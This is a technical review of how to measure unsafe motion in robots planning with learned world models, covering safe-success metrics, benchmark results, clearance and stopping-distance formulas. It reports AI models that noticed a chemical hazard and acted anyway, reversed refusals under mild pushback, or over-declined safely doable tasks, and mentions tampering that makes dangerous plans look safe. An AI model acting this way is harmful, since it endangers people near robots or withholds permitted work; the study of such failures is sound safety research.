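# Measuring unsafe motion in robots and vehicles that plan with learned world models

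## How a robot plans with a learned world model

A world model is a learned model that represents the current situation and predicts how it will change if a machine acts in a given way. A robot or self-driving car can use one to compare several courses of action before committing to any. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of such systems, starting with World Models (2018). Later ones include PlaNet (2019), which planned from streams of images; DayDreamer (2022), which learned on physical robots; and models from 2026 that output a predicted future and motor commands together.

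A world model predicts what would happen if the robot took a given action. Another component uses these predictions to choose what the robot does. This can be a planner, which searches among possible actions, or a policy, which is a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) includes this separation in its definitions. The separation matters for safety because a robot can have a good model and a poor planner, or the reverse.

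From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a robot arm carries a cup across a table towards a person's hand, which rests on the table 0.40 m away. The model might place the hand further away than it is, or place it correctly but wrongly predict that the arm will stop in time. In either case, a motion that ends against the person's fingers looks harmless in advance. Many such mistakes do no damage, because the planner would have taken a different route anyway or the arm stops early for some other reason. The empirical questions are therefore whether a wrong estimate of the present or a wrong prediction of the future leads to a dangerous executed path (the motion the machine makes, with its positions, speeds and contacts over time), and how we could find out.

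### The estimate and the prediction

No robot has direct access to the state of the world. It has a record of observations $o$, such as camera images and joint angles, and of its own past actions $a$. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, the first half of a world model compresses that record into

$$z_t = e_\theta(o_{\le t}, a_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters. This $z_t$ is the state estimate, the system's internal picture of the present: where things are, how they move, what they are. The second half predicts one step ahead. Slightly shortened, it reads

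$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t).$$

Given the state estimate and a candidate action, the model produces a probability distribution over the next state, the reward $r_t$ (a score for progress on the task) and the safety cost $c_t$ (a penalty applied when the step breaks a safety constraint). Many well-known models do not include a safety cost. The paper on DreamerV3, one of the systems below, instead uses $c_t$ for a flag that indicates whether the episode continues.

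This definition does not require $z_t$ to equal the physical state. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. For example, a model that learned only from rewards for delivering cups could omit the exact position of a hand from $z_t$ and predict those rewards just as well.

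To look further ahead, the system combines the predicted $z_{t+1}$ with the next action in the sequence to predict $z_{t+2}$, and so on for $H$ steps. The result is an imagined future, or rollout. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats good one-step prediction and usable multi-step simulation as separate achievements, since each step inherits the error of the one before. It requires a rollout to stay coherent over the whole horizon, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the laws of its domain. None of these requirements implies the others. For example, a model might generate a smooth, physically plausible video in which the cup behaves much the same whatever the arm does, and a planner could not use it to tell which actions to avoid.

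### One control cycle

Each cycle begins with a camera image and joint-sensor readings of the arm's pose. The encoder combines these with the history into a state estimate, which should include a hand 0.40 m away. The planner then proposes candidate action sequences. One might slow down and set the cup on the table short of the hand, another might swing around the hand, and a third might carry straight on. The world model rolls out each sequence, and a scoring rule adds up the predicted rewards and subtracts the predicted safety cost, if the model has one. The planner picks the sequence with the best total. Some systems then run a predictive safety check, which approves or blocks the chosen action based on its predicted outcome. The motors execute the first part of the sequence, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

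TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested on 104 simulated control tasks, is a clean instance. At every decision step it samples many action sequences and scores each one by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h} R(z_{t+h},a_{t+h}) \;+\; \gamma^{H} Q(z_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

$R$ is the predicted reward at each imagined step, $Q$ is a learned estimate of all reward beyond the horizon, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The planner shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored well and repeats this a fixed number of times. It then executes only the first action and plans again, starting from the previous solution. Neither $R$ nor $Q$ is a safety cost, so an engineer who wants the robot to keep away from the hand has to build that into the reward.

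Robots that run large neural networks seldom replan at every step. They issue an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands sent together before the system takes in a new image. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, describes the same planning cycle applied to chunks. The robot generates several candidate chunks, predicts the state each would lead to and the value of that state, and executes the chunk with the highest value. This planning raised the task completion rate by 12.5 percent on average in two difficult real-world tasks. Human demonstrations cover almost only successful outcomes, so a model trained on them alone learns little about what happens when an action goes wrong. The developers had to record the robot's own attempts, including failures, before the model's predictions were good enough to plan with.

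### How old the robot's information is

While a robot works through a chunk it runs open loop, as *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) puts it: nothing that happens in front of the camera alters the commands. It closes the loop when it observes the result and replans. Evaluators use the same pair of words for tests. An open-loop test scores a plan as first produced, and a closed-loop test lets the system act, observe and replan. (Chu and colleagues warn of yet another use, in which "closing the loop" means revising the model itself from evidence gathered in deployment. That sense plays no part here.)

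Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, measured how performance suffers when objects move while a robot executes a chunk of actions without using new images. They distinguish the prediction horizon, the number of actions in a chunk, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before it replans. In two simulated benchmarks, the best prediction horizon was about one second of motion (25 steps at 25 commands per second in one, and 30 steps at 30 commands per second in the other). A robot that executed all 25 steps would base its last command on an image nearly a second old, not counting the network's computing time. In that time, an object on the faster of their conveyor belts, which ran at 5 cm/s, moves about 5 cm, and a hand can move much farther.

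Replanning more often does not always help. Li and colleagues found that one saved version of their policy did best with 5 executed steps per chunk and another with 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so a robot that replanned early saw nearly the same scene, predicted the same slow start and made little progress. With 10 steps per chunk, policies that stopped to compute the next chunk succeeded in 20% of conveyor trials, while methods that computed it during the motion succeeded in 60 to 75%. On the fast belt, raising the command rate from 20 to 30 per second increased one method's successes from 2 to 14 out of 15 trials. These samples are small, but the last difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

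All of those figures are success rates, and engineers usually tune the execution horizon for success on a particular task. The best setting for catching a cube on a belt may not be the best for stopping short of a hand. For example, at the higher command rate the robot finishes the same chunk sooner, so the arm presumably moves faster.

### Where an error can enter

Every step of the cycle can go wrong, and Wang and colleagues describe the path from a disturbance to an injury as a chain. A source of risk changes the state estimate $z_t$, which changes the predicted futures and then the estimated safety cost of the candidate plans. This changes the ranking of the plans, so the robot acts differently and causes harm. An error can stop at any link. For example, if the model gets the colour of a cup wrong, the ranking probably won't change. An error can also start partway along the chain, as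 when the estimate and the prediction are both correct but the scoring rule penalises touching a person too lightly.

In the cup scene, a sleeve might hide the fingers from the camera. The state estimate might still place the hand where it was before the person moved it. The rollout might show the arm braking harder than its motors can. The planner's search for the highest score also tends to find action sequences whose outcomes the model overrates. A safety check that relies on the same faulty prediction will pass the motion. Even a sound plan can fail if the command arrives late.

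Such errors have different causes. Ordinary model error is the inaccuracy that remains even in situations like those in the training data. Unfamiliar conditions, such as a new kitchen, a gloved hand or odd lighting, take the model outside that data. Tampering is the deliberate alteration of the training data, the sensor readings or another part of the system. Liu and colleagues ask whether a model corrupted in this way can make a dangerous future appear safe. The person at the table suffers the same harm whatever the cause, so one measure of danger along the executed path can serve for all three. Claims about safety must still be made separately for each cause because, as Wang and colleagues argue, a system's resistance to random noise is not evidence that it can resist an attacker who adapts.

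### What an evaluator can see

To trace a collision back along that chain, an evaluator needs a record of what the system predicted, but not every design produces one.

Latent planners predict in a compressed code, a vector of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, the component that would turn the code back into images, so an evaluator can log its predicted rewards and values but would have to train a separate readout to see the future in which the arm passes the hand. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which does have a decoder. Given five images of a four-legged robot and the actions to come, it predicted the next 45 frames. DreamerV3 is a planner only in a loose sense, because its policy learns from imagined futures during training and then picks actions "without lookahead planning"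 once at work. An evaluator can generate and watch a rollout after an accident, but the robot did not use one to choose its actions.

Video world models predict images, so anyone can watch the future they predict. Several of them simulate driving. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines one of these, Vista, which continues a road scene from three initial frames. Measuring the predicted motion is harder than watching it. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary colour images encode the spatial structure of a scene only implicitly, so the evaluator must first estimate the distance between cup and hand from the pixels. The images may also look convincing but show wrong physics.

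World-action models produce a predicted future and the actions to be executed. In DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters that Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built at NVIDIA, the joint prediction factors into two parts:

$$\pi(o_{\text{future}}, a \mid \text{past}) = \pi(o_{\text{future}} \mid \text{past}) \times \pi(a \mid o_{\text{future}}, \text{past}).$$

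A planner starts from an action and predicts what will follow. This model in effect reverses that order by predicting a video of how the task will proceed and inferring the actions that would produce it, although a single network learns both parts together. The video therefore shows what the actions are meant to achieve but does not test whether they will. For example, it might show the cup stopping short of the hand while the commands carry it further. Ye and colleagues identify this misalignment as a design problem and train video and action under a shared objective to reduce it. After each chunk, they also replace the predicted frames with real camera images, which stops old errors from accumulating. The system produces a new chunk about seven times a second.

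Even with a design of this type, the evaluator may see only part of the predicted future. *Cosmos Policy* predicts the scene at the end of a chunk but none of the moments in between, so an arm could brush the hand midway and still finish in a pose that looks fine. *Fast-WAM* (2026) uses video prediction only in training. At run time it produces actions without generating the future first, and it stayed competitive with versions that do generate it. *iWAM* (2026) found that this holds for familiar tasks but that Fast-WAM falls well behind on unseen tasks and environments. If that result holds up, the design with no predicted future to inspect is also weaker in unfamiliar conditions, where an evaluator would most want to inspect one.

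Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA and RT-1, map camera images and an instruction to robot actions and usually don't output a predicted future. Baraldi and colleagues count both as world models, but the narrower definition adopted above requires a model to predict what an action will lead to. Liu and colleagues take a middle position, that such models encode expectations about objects and motion without exposing them. Whichever label is used, if an arm controlled by such a model strikes the hand of the person at the table, the investigator has the camera images, the commands and the executed path, but no forecast to compare them with.

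## What success rates and refusal rates leave out

Suppose the arm in the cup example hits the person's fingers on its way across the table, then sets the cup down in the right place. This episode counts as a success, because the task success rate is the share of episodes in which a system reaches the goal state, however it gets there. Most established tests of robot manipulation score robots this way, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field. Some tests of longer tasks also give partial credit, by dividing the number of finished subtasks by the total, but this score doesn't fall if the arm bruises someone between two subtasks.

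The refusal rate is the share of harmful instructions that a system declines in words. It also misses accidents that happen while the system carries out a harmless request, such as "Put the cup next to the plate," because it covers only harmful instructions.

### Counting safe successes

An evaluator can repair the success rate by recording two facts about each episode instead of one. In the notation of *SafeStage* (2026), $S_i$ is 1 if the robot achieves the goal in episode $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $V_i$ is 1 if the robot breaks the safety condition for that task. Over $N$ episodes,

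$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad SSR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(1-V_i), \qquad USR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i V_i.$$

$SR$ is the ordinary success rate. $SSR$, the safe success rate, is the share of all episodes that are successful and safe, and $USR$ is the share that are successful but unsafe. Every success is either safe or unsafe, so $SR = SSR + USR$.

In a hypothetical example, two arms each try to deliver the cup 100 times. The safety condition is that neither the arm nor the cup ever touches the hand.

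| | No contact with the hand | Contact with the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cup reaches its place | Safe success: arm A 76, arm B 50 | Unsafe success: arm A 4, arm B 30 |
| Cup does not reach its place | Safe failure: arm A 19, arm B 10 | Unsafe failure: arm A 1, arm B 10 |

Both arms deliver 80 cups, but arm A touches the hand in 5 episodes and arm B in 40. Their safe success rates are 76% and 50%.

Publishing a success rate ($SR$) and a safety rate ($R$) is not enough to determine the safe success rate ($SSR$). Arm B succeeds in 80% of episodes and is safe in 60%. If all 20 of its failures had been unsafe, its safe success rate would be 60%, and if all of them had been safe, it would be 40%. In general, $SSR$ can lie anywhere between $\max(0,\, SR + R - 1)$ and $\min(SR, R)$.

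The safe success rate also doesn't distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones. If arm A had touched the hand in all 20 of its failures, the rate would still be 76%, which is a reason to publish all four cells. $V_i$ also treats a brush against a sleeve the same as a crushed finger, so measures of distance and force are needed to tell them apart.

Some researchers report safe successes as a share of all successes rather than of all episodes. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, had language models plan household chores in a simulator and divided the safe success rate by the success rate ($SSR/SR$). With one prompting method, GPT-4 completed 66.3% of the tasks, 83.3% of those safely. With another, it completed 60.3%, 90.0% of those safely. The second method's share is higher because it completed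 fewer tasks unsafely (6% of all tasks against 11%). It also completed slightly fewer tasks safely (about 54% against 55%).

### How far success and safe success come apart

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured all four cells for 13 AI agents in *BeSafe-Bench*. They took tasks from existing simulators and had GPT-5 rewrite them so that each contained a hazard but no malicious intent from the user. Five of the agents operate websites or phones, and the other eight control simulated robots. The table shows results for six of those eight, as percentages of episodes. The first three choose from ready-made skills such as picking up an object or opening a container, and the last three are vision-language-action models that output arm motions.

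| System | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.8 | 24.8 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (Instruct) | 57.8 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 5.0 | 37.3 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 55.3 | 19.9 | 35.4 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| OpenVLA | 49.8 | 30.0 | 19.8 | 28.5 | 21.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.9 | 35.2 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 25.4 |
| π0.5 | 23.9 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 38.3 | 37.8 |

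(For OpenVLA's unsafe failures Li, Lin and colleagues print 51.67, which would make the row add up to 130. The value here is the one that the other three cells imply.)

GPT-5 has the highest success rate, but most of its successes are unsafe. The percentages for the first three systems are consistent with a set of 161 tasks. If that was the number of tasks, GPT-5 completed 13 more than Qwen3-VL but 2 fewer safely, so the two are about level on safe success and GPT-5's entire lead comes from unsafe completions. The best of all 13 agents, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded safely in 35.2% of episodes.

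These rates do not estimate how often a robot would cause harm on an ordinary day, because every task was designed to contain a hazard. GPT-5 also wrote the hazards, served as one of the judges and was one of the models tested, which is not ideal. For the robots, at least, task completion depends mainly on the final position and condition of objects, which a program can check.

Other tests of vision-language-action models also found that a model can complete a task unsafely, even when the task has not been rewritten. In *SafeManip* (2026), 29% to 42% of episodes on one set of household tasks broke at least one safety property, depending on the model, and some of those episodes were successes. On a second set, the range was 3% to 27%. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), the models ranked differently by safety than by success, and a small pilot with a physical arm also found unsafe successes.

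A safety score can repeat the mistake of the success rate if the evaluator applies it only to the final state. Huang and colleagues guard against this by requiring two kinds of constraint to hold:

$$\text{IsSafe} = \Big(\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} c_{\text{proc}}(a_i, s_{i-1})\Big) \wedge c_{\text{term}}(s_n).$$

The wedge means "and". Each action $a_i$ must be safe in the state $s_{i-1}$ in which the robot takes it, and the final state $s_n$ must be safe. Hitting a hand breaks a process constraint, which applies to the actions, while leaving the stove on breaks a termination constraint, which applies to the final state.

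A planner's safety in the final state can differ greatly from its safety along the way. In *BeSafe-Bench*, Qwen3-VL satisfied 74% of the safety conditions on the final state but only 9% of those that applied along the way. An evaluator who checked only the final state would have ranked it the safest of the five planners. GPT-5 satisfied 45% and 49%, respectively. Huang and colleagues instead found many more violations in final states than in actions, but they counted violations rather than the share of conditions satisfied, and they used a lookup table that links actions and objects to hazards. Which kind of violation appears more often may depend mostly on which hazards the evaluator chose to check for.

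### Failed and dangerous are different things

A robot arm serving tea can fail by stopping halfway across the table with the cup in the air, which harms nobody, or by tipping hot tea over the person's hand. Both count as zero in the success rate, so a 20% failure rate doesn't mean a 20% accident rate.

Failure and danger tend to go together. *SafeManip* measured how often a robot broke a safety rule on the occasions when the rule applied. For every model tested, this rate was between 1.7 and about 7 times as high in failed episodes as in successful ones, so a rise in the success rate is some evidence of a rise in safety. But successful episodes still carried a risk of 0.7% to 4.1% per occasion. If a task presents ten such occasions and they are independent, the robot has a 7% to 34% chance of breaking a rule at least once in a successful episode.

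The opposite mistake is to treat inaction as safety, since a robot that fails before it gets near the hazard will look careful. In the *BeSafe-Bench* results, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 have almost the same safety rate, 53.0% and 52.2%, but about two thirds of OpenVLA-OFT's safe episodes are completed tasks, while almost three quarters of π0.5's are failures.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) has a way to separate the two. It labels an episode "vacuous-safe" if the robot never engages with any object in the task, and it computes the violation rate among the remaining episodes separately:

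$$\Pr[\text{violation}] = \Pr[\text{engaged}] \times \Pr[\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}].$$

A third invented arm fails to reach the cup in 60 of 100 episodes and touches the person's hand in 10 of the other 40. Its overall violation rate is 10%, well below arm B's 40%, but its rate is 25% in the episodes where it reaches the cup. If an engineer then improves the arm so that it always reaches the cup and changes nothing else, the overall rate could rise to 25%, and the arm would seem to have become more dangerous.

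### What a refusal rate counts

The refusal rate comes from chatbot testing, where the output is text and declining a request prevents whatever harm the answer would have done. It fits robots less well. A planner such as TD-MPC2 produces no text, so it has no refusal rate. A world-action model may accept instructions in words, but its output is not text either.

A robot that uses language can refuse 100% of harmful requests by refusing every request. Its refusal rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of harmless requests the robot accepts.

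Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, tested refusal and planning separately. Their framework, SAFEL, uses 942 household scenarios. In a little over half, the instruction is openly malicious and the model should refuse. In the rest the instruction is ordinary but the situation has a catch, such as a request to toast a sandwich that is still in flammable wrapping. Here the model should accept and write a plan that removes the wrapping first. A symbolic simulator, which tracks facts about objects and does not model physical motion, then runs the plan step by step. These are the results for 6 of the 13 language models:

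| Model | Malicious commands refused (%) | Safe, working plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.3 | 44.75 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2 | 41.75 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 95.2 | 36.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.8 | 26.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.8 | 20.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.1 | 0.00 |

All 13 models accepted all the ordinary requests, so no model's refusal score came from declining everything. The model with the highest refusal rate wrote no safe plans.

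That zero does not mean that Llama-3.2-3B would cause an accident every time, because Son and colleagues count any plan that does not run through to the safe goal as an error, and some of those errors would leave a real robot standing still. o1 made errors in 55.25% of the scenarios. Grammar errors, in which the robot could not carry out the plan because it contained undefined actions or objects, account for 12.25 percentage points. Another 4.75 points are plans that ran but missed the goal, and 4.25 points are attempts to use an object in a way that it does not allow. The remaining 34 points are plans that leave out a necessary step. These probably account for most of the danger, because a real toaster will switch on whether or not somebody has removed the wrapping. A fair estimate of how often o1's plans were dangerous would therefore be closer to a third of the scenarios.

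### From chat to a moving arm

In SAFEL a model refuses or plans in text, and it might behave differently when its output moves an arm. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), language models refused 73% of harmful requests from a chat user and 84% when the text was about a robot, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. In 612 trials with a physical arm, six of the models refused 18% of the time. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text but refused none in 201 trials on the arm. The drop varied by request. One task with a doll drew the most refusals on the physical arm, 70 in 118 trials, although both Claude models had agreed to it every time a chat user asked.

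*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compares chat and robot control using instructions that are always harmless, so that the hazard lies in the scene. In one of the eleven tasks, a person asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. In another, the robot has to prepare a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed. The model always has access to the information that reveals the hazard, and the only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

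Six vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, did each task ten times in each of six settings. In the first, a chat user describes a scene and asks what an imaginary robot should do. In the last, the model controls a simulated arm in a closed loop, receiving camera images and issuing one command at a time. In the four settings between these, the model is told that it is the robot, sees an image instead of the description, writes a complete plan in robot commands, or runs the closed loop with text reports instead of images. If the model declines, the operator pushes back up to three times without adding information about the hazard.

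In the closed-loop settings, a program checks the simulator's state throughout the episode and marks the episode unsafe if any state is unsafe. A model that puts the knife in the toy box and then takes it out again still scores as unsafe. Alt also ran a harmless version of each task (a wooden spoon in place of the knife) to catch models that refuse too often.

| Model | Unsafe in chat (%) | Unsafe in the simulator (%) | Harmless tasks not completed in the simulator (%) |
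|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 80 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 80 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 90 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | 23 | 5 |

Across all six models, the share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, and it rose in every one of the eleven tasks. The three open-weight models went from fairly safe to mostly unsafe, while the three closed models showed no measurable rise, so the average describes neither group well. Eleven tasks are also too few to determine which change of setting matters most. Only the change from a written description to an image had an effect distinguishable from chance.

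Part of the rise could in principle come from the scoring, because another language model graded the chat answers while a program read the results from the simulator. Alt labelled 50 of the chat answers by hand and agreed with the grader on 48. In the other two cases, the grader had marked the answer unsafe and Alt considered it safe. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest the true gap is, if anything, larger than measured.

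In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, noted that its two liquids would produce chlorine gas, planned to pour first and mention it afterwards, and did so. In the closed loop alone, the model flagged the hazard before acting in 55% of the unsafe episodes and never mentioned it in 32%. Some of the difference arises because there is less text to search before a command than in a complete chat answer. Still, unnoticed hazards seem to account for a larger share of unsafe episodes once the robot is at work than the overall figure suggests.

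A refusal rate also depends on whether the test continues after the operator pushes back. In the closed loop, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in 2 of 220 hazardous episodes, so a test that ended with its first reply would rate it 1% unsafe. It complied in 54 more episodes after the operator pushed back, which raises the unsafe rate to 25%. Across all the models, most reversals came after the operator's first and mildest reply, a plain reassurance. The two GPT models never reversed in 1,131 episodes with pushback.

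The results for OpenAI's models are hard to reconcile with those from *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, where two OpenAI models refused nothing on the physical arm. The model versions, the tasks and the way the models control the arm all differ, so either result might change under the other's conditions. This is a reason not to assume that a refusal rate measured on one robot applies to another.

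*SayDo* leaves motion almost untested. The models issue commands such as "pick" and "pour", and conventional motion planners work out how the arm moves. In 398 of 3,800 closed-loop episodes, the test software finished putting down an object when the arm had trouble doing so. The benchmark can therefore show that a model decided to put a knife in a toy box, but not whether the arm would pass too close to a child's face on the way there.

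### Looking for the danger inside the model

If a model's words are a poor guide to danger, its internal states might be a better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, looked for signs of danger in instructions such as "microwave an egg", which are harmless in wording but physically dangerous to carry out. They call these "physical jailbreaks", although no attacker is involved, and contrast them with openly harmful instructions such as "ignite the curtain".

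Their method is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a network. As a language model processes an instruction $x$, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h(x)$. The probe gives each number a weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability that the instruction is unsafe:

$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top h(x) + b).$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labelled instructions, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. This training does not change the language model.

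The probe correctly classified 86% to 88% of 600 household instructions from SafeAgentBench, an existing benchmark, depending on the size of the language model. It caught 79% to 82% of the physical hazards and wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of the safe instructions. Asking the same language models directly whether an instruction was safe caught more hazards, 85% to 96%, but blocked 25% to 39% of the safe instructions. Llama Guard 3-1B, a filter for harmful text, caught none of the hazards. A probe trained only on openly harmful wording caught 20% to 33% of the physical hazards. The language models evidently represent the two kinds of danger differently, so a detector for one kind works poorly on the other.

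Wang, Wang and colleagues report that a classifier that only counts words reached 80% on the same benchmark, because the safe and unsafe instructions use different vocabulary. A good score therefore doesn't require any grasp of physics. The team then built a harder set in which each object and each place appears in both safe and unsafe instructions, and the label depends on the combination of the two. The word-counting classifier dropped to chance on this set.

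On this set, the probe averaged about 67% accuracy across safe and unsafe instructions when tested on combinations it had not seen in training. It missed 31% of the unsafe instructions and flagged 35% of the safe ones. When asked directly, the language models averaged 54% to 58% because they called most of the safe instructions unsafe, and a model with 72 billion parameters did no better than one with 3 billion. The hidden states therefore contain some information about physical danger that the models do not use well when they answer. However, the probe misses too many unsafe instructions to serve as a robot's only protection.

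Improving the probe would not help in the cup scene, because its only input is the instruction, without camera images or a description of the room. "Put the cup next to the plate" is the same sentence whether or not a hand lies in between, so the probe must give both cases the same score.

### Why keep both measures

SAFEL, *SayDo* and the probe experiments test language models as planners that decide what a robot should do and leave the movement to another system. They show that refusal is not enough, but they do not show how a learned world model fails, because none of them uses one to predict the arm's motion. The vision-language-action models in *BeSafe-Bench* produce motion but do not predict what will happen next. For a planner that uses rollouts, these studies provide a way to score outcomes and a warning about what the usual scores miss, but studying the planner's failures requires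 other experiments.

Refusal still matters. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to stir drain cleaner into a guest's tea. The arm could do this slowly and smoothly, well away from everyone in the room. The motion would pass tests of clearance and force, and the task would succeed. The harm comes from the purpose of the task, so the natural protection is a robot that understands the request and declines it. In SAFEL, 11 of the 13 models refused more than 84% of malicious commands in text. Those refusals are useful if the models still refuse when they control a real arm and the operator insists.

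A safety evaluation also needs to measure success, because an arm that is switched off causes no collisions. *SayDo* shows a less extreme version of this problem. Ten of its tasks have a variant with a safe way to do what the person asked, such as putting the knife on a clear strip of worktop. In the closed loop, the two GPT models almost never acted unsafely on these variants, but they completed only 16% of them and declined or asked a question in the other 84%. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 53% safely and acted unsafely in 3%. On the original tasks, which have no safe way to comply, the GPT models are the better choice because they are much safer. A buyer who saw only the rate of unsafe actions would pick a GPT model for both kinds of task. In a kitchen where there is usually somewhere else to put the knife, that robot would leave most of the work undone.

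## Measuring danger along the executed path

The safe success rate doesn't measure how badly an episode broke a safety condition, so an evaluator also has to measure the motion. Liu and colleagues group the usual measures (collisions, forbidden contacts, unsafe distances, broken rules and accumulated cost) separately from task success. An evaluator can compute nearly all of them from a single log. At each time step, the log should record the clock time, the positions and velocities of the arm, the cup and the person's hand, the joint angles, and any contact forces.

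The positions should come from the simulator or a separate tracking system, because the robot's own state estimate may be wrong. If the robot estimates that the hand is 10 cm farther away than it is, a clearance based on that estimate will be 10 cm too large, and the log could show a gap where there was a collision.

### Contact and clearance

To count forbidden contacts, the evaluator first lists the pairs of things that must not touch. The gripper may touch the cup, for example, but neither may touch the hand. If $k_t$ is 1 while a forbidden pair is in contact and 0 otherwise, the count is

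$$N_{\text{contact}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}[k_t = 1 \text{ and } k_{t-1} = 0].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The measure counts only the start of each contact, so ten seconds of pressure on the fingers adds 1, a cup that rattles against a knuckle may add 3, and a near miss at full speed adds nothing.

Near misses do appear in the clearance, the distance between the machine and the nearest thing it must not touch. With $p$ ranging over all points on the arm and the cup, and $q$ over all points on the person,

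$$d(t) = \min_{p,\,q} \lVert p - q \rVert, \qquad d_{\min} = \min_t d(t).$$

The minimum clearance in the log depends on the sampling rate. At ten samples per second, an arm moving at 0.8 m/s covers 8 cm between samples. If it passes the hand with 2 cm to spare, halfway between two samples, it is 4 cm along its path from the closest point at each of them, and the log shows a minimum clearance of about 4.5 cm.

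Minimum clearance also leaves out speed. Passing 5 cm from someone's fingers at walking pace is riskier than doing it at a crawl.

### Time and distance to stop

Time to collision brings in speed by dividing the clearance by the closing speed $v_c$, the rate at which the gap shrinks:

$$\text{TTC}(t) = \frac{d(t)}{v_c(t)} \quad \text{when } v_c(t) > 0.$$

In the cup scene, the arm moves at 0.8 m/s towards a hand 0.40 m away, so the time to collision is 0.5 s. A gripper moving at 2 cm/s, 1 cm from contact, has the same time to collision, although its collision would hardly matter. Time to collision also doesn't depend on how well the machine can brake.

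Stopping distance does. If the arm takes $t_r$ seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate $b$, it travels

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 0.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.32 m, of which 0.16 m is covered before the brakes act and 0.16 m while they do. If the clearance is 0.40 m, the stopping margin, which is the clearance minus the stopping distance, is 0.08 m.

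The arm needs 0.2 s to react and 0.4 s to brake, 0.6 s in total. This is longer than the time to collision, but the arm still stops before it reaches the hand. Time to collision is calculated for a constant speed, and a braking arm takes longer to cover the same distance. An alarm that compared the two times would give a false alarm here.

The margin of 0.08 m disappears if the reaction takes 0.3 s instead of 0.2 s. The reaction time must be counted from a change in the scene to the start of braking, so it includes the age of the camera image, the computing time, and whatever remains of the current action chunk. If a person puts a hand on the table just after the robot has taken the image for a one-second chunk, the reaction time is at least 1 s and the stopping distance is at least 0.96 m. Wang and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle,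 plans a path through it, and then has too little time to stop because execution lags. Weak brakes also lengthen the stopping distance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists both slow reactions and weak brakes among the faults that can turn an acceptable plan into unsafe motion.

People also move. If the hand comes towards the arm at speed $v_h$ during the whole stop, the arm needs an additional

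$$v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

At a modest 0.3 m/s this adds 0.18 m, so the arm needs 0.50 m but has only 0.40 m. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a related concept, the protective separation distance, in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. This distance is the shortest permissible between any hazardous moving part and any person, and it may vary during the motion. The rules for it now form a binding annex of the second edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

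### The force of a contact

When contact occurs, the evaluator needs its force, in newtons (N), and its pressure, the force per unit of area. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes clamped contact, where the robot can trap a body part against another object, from free contact, where the body part can recoil. If the arm pushes the cup down on the person's fingers, the contact is clamped because the fingers are trapped against the table, while a sideways nudge is free contact.

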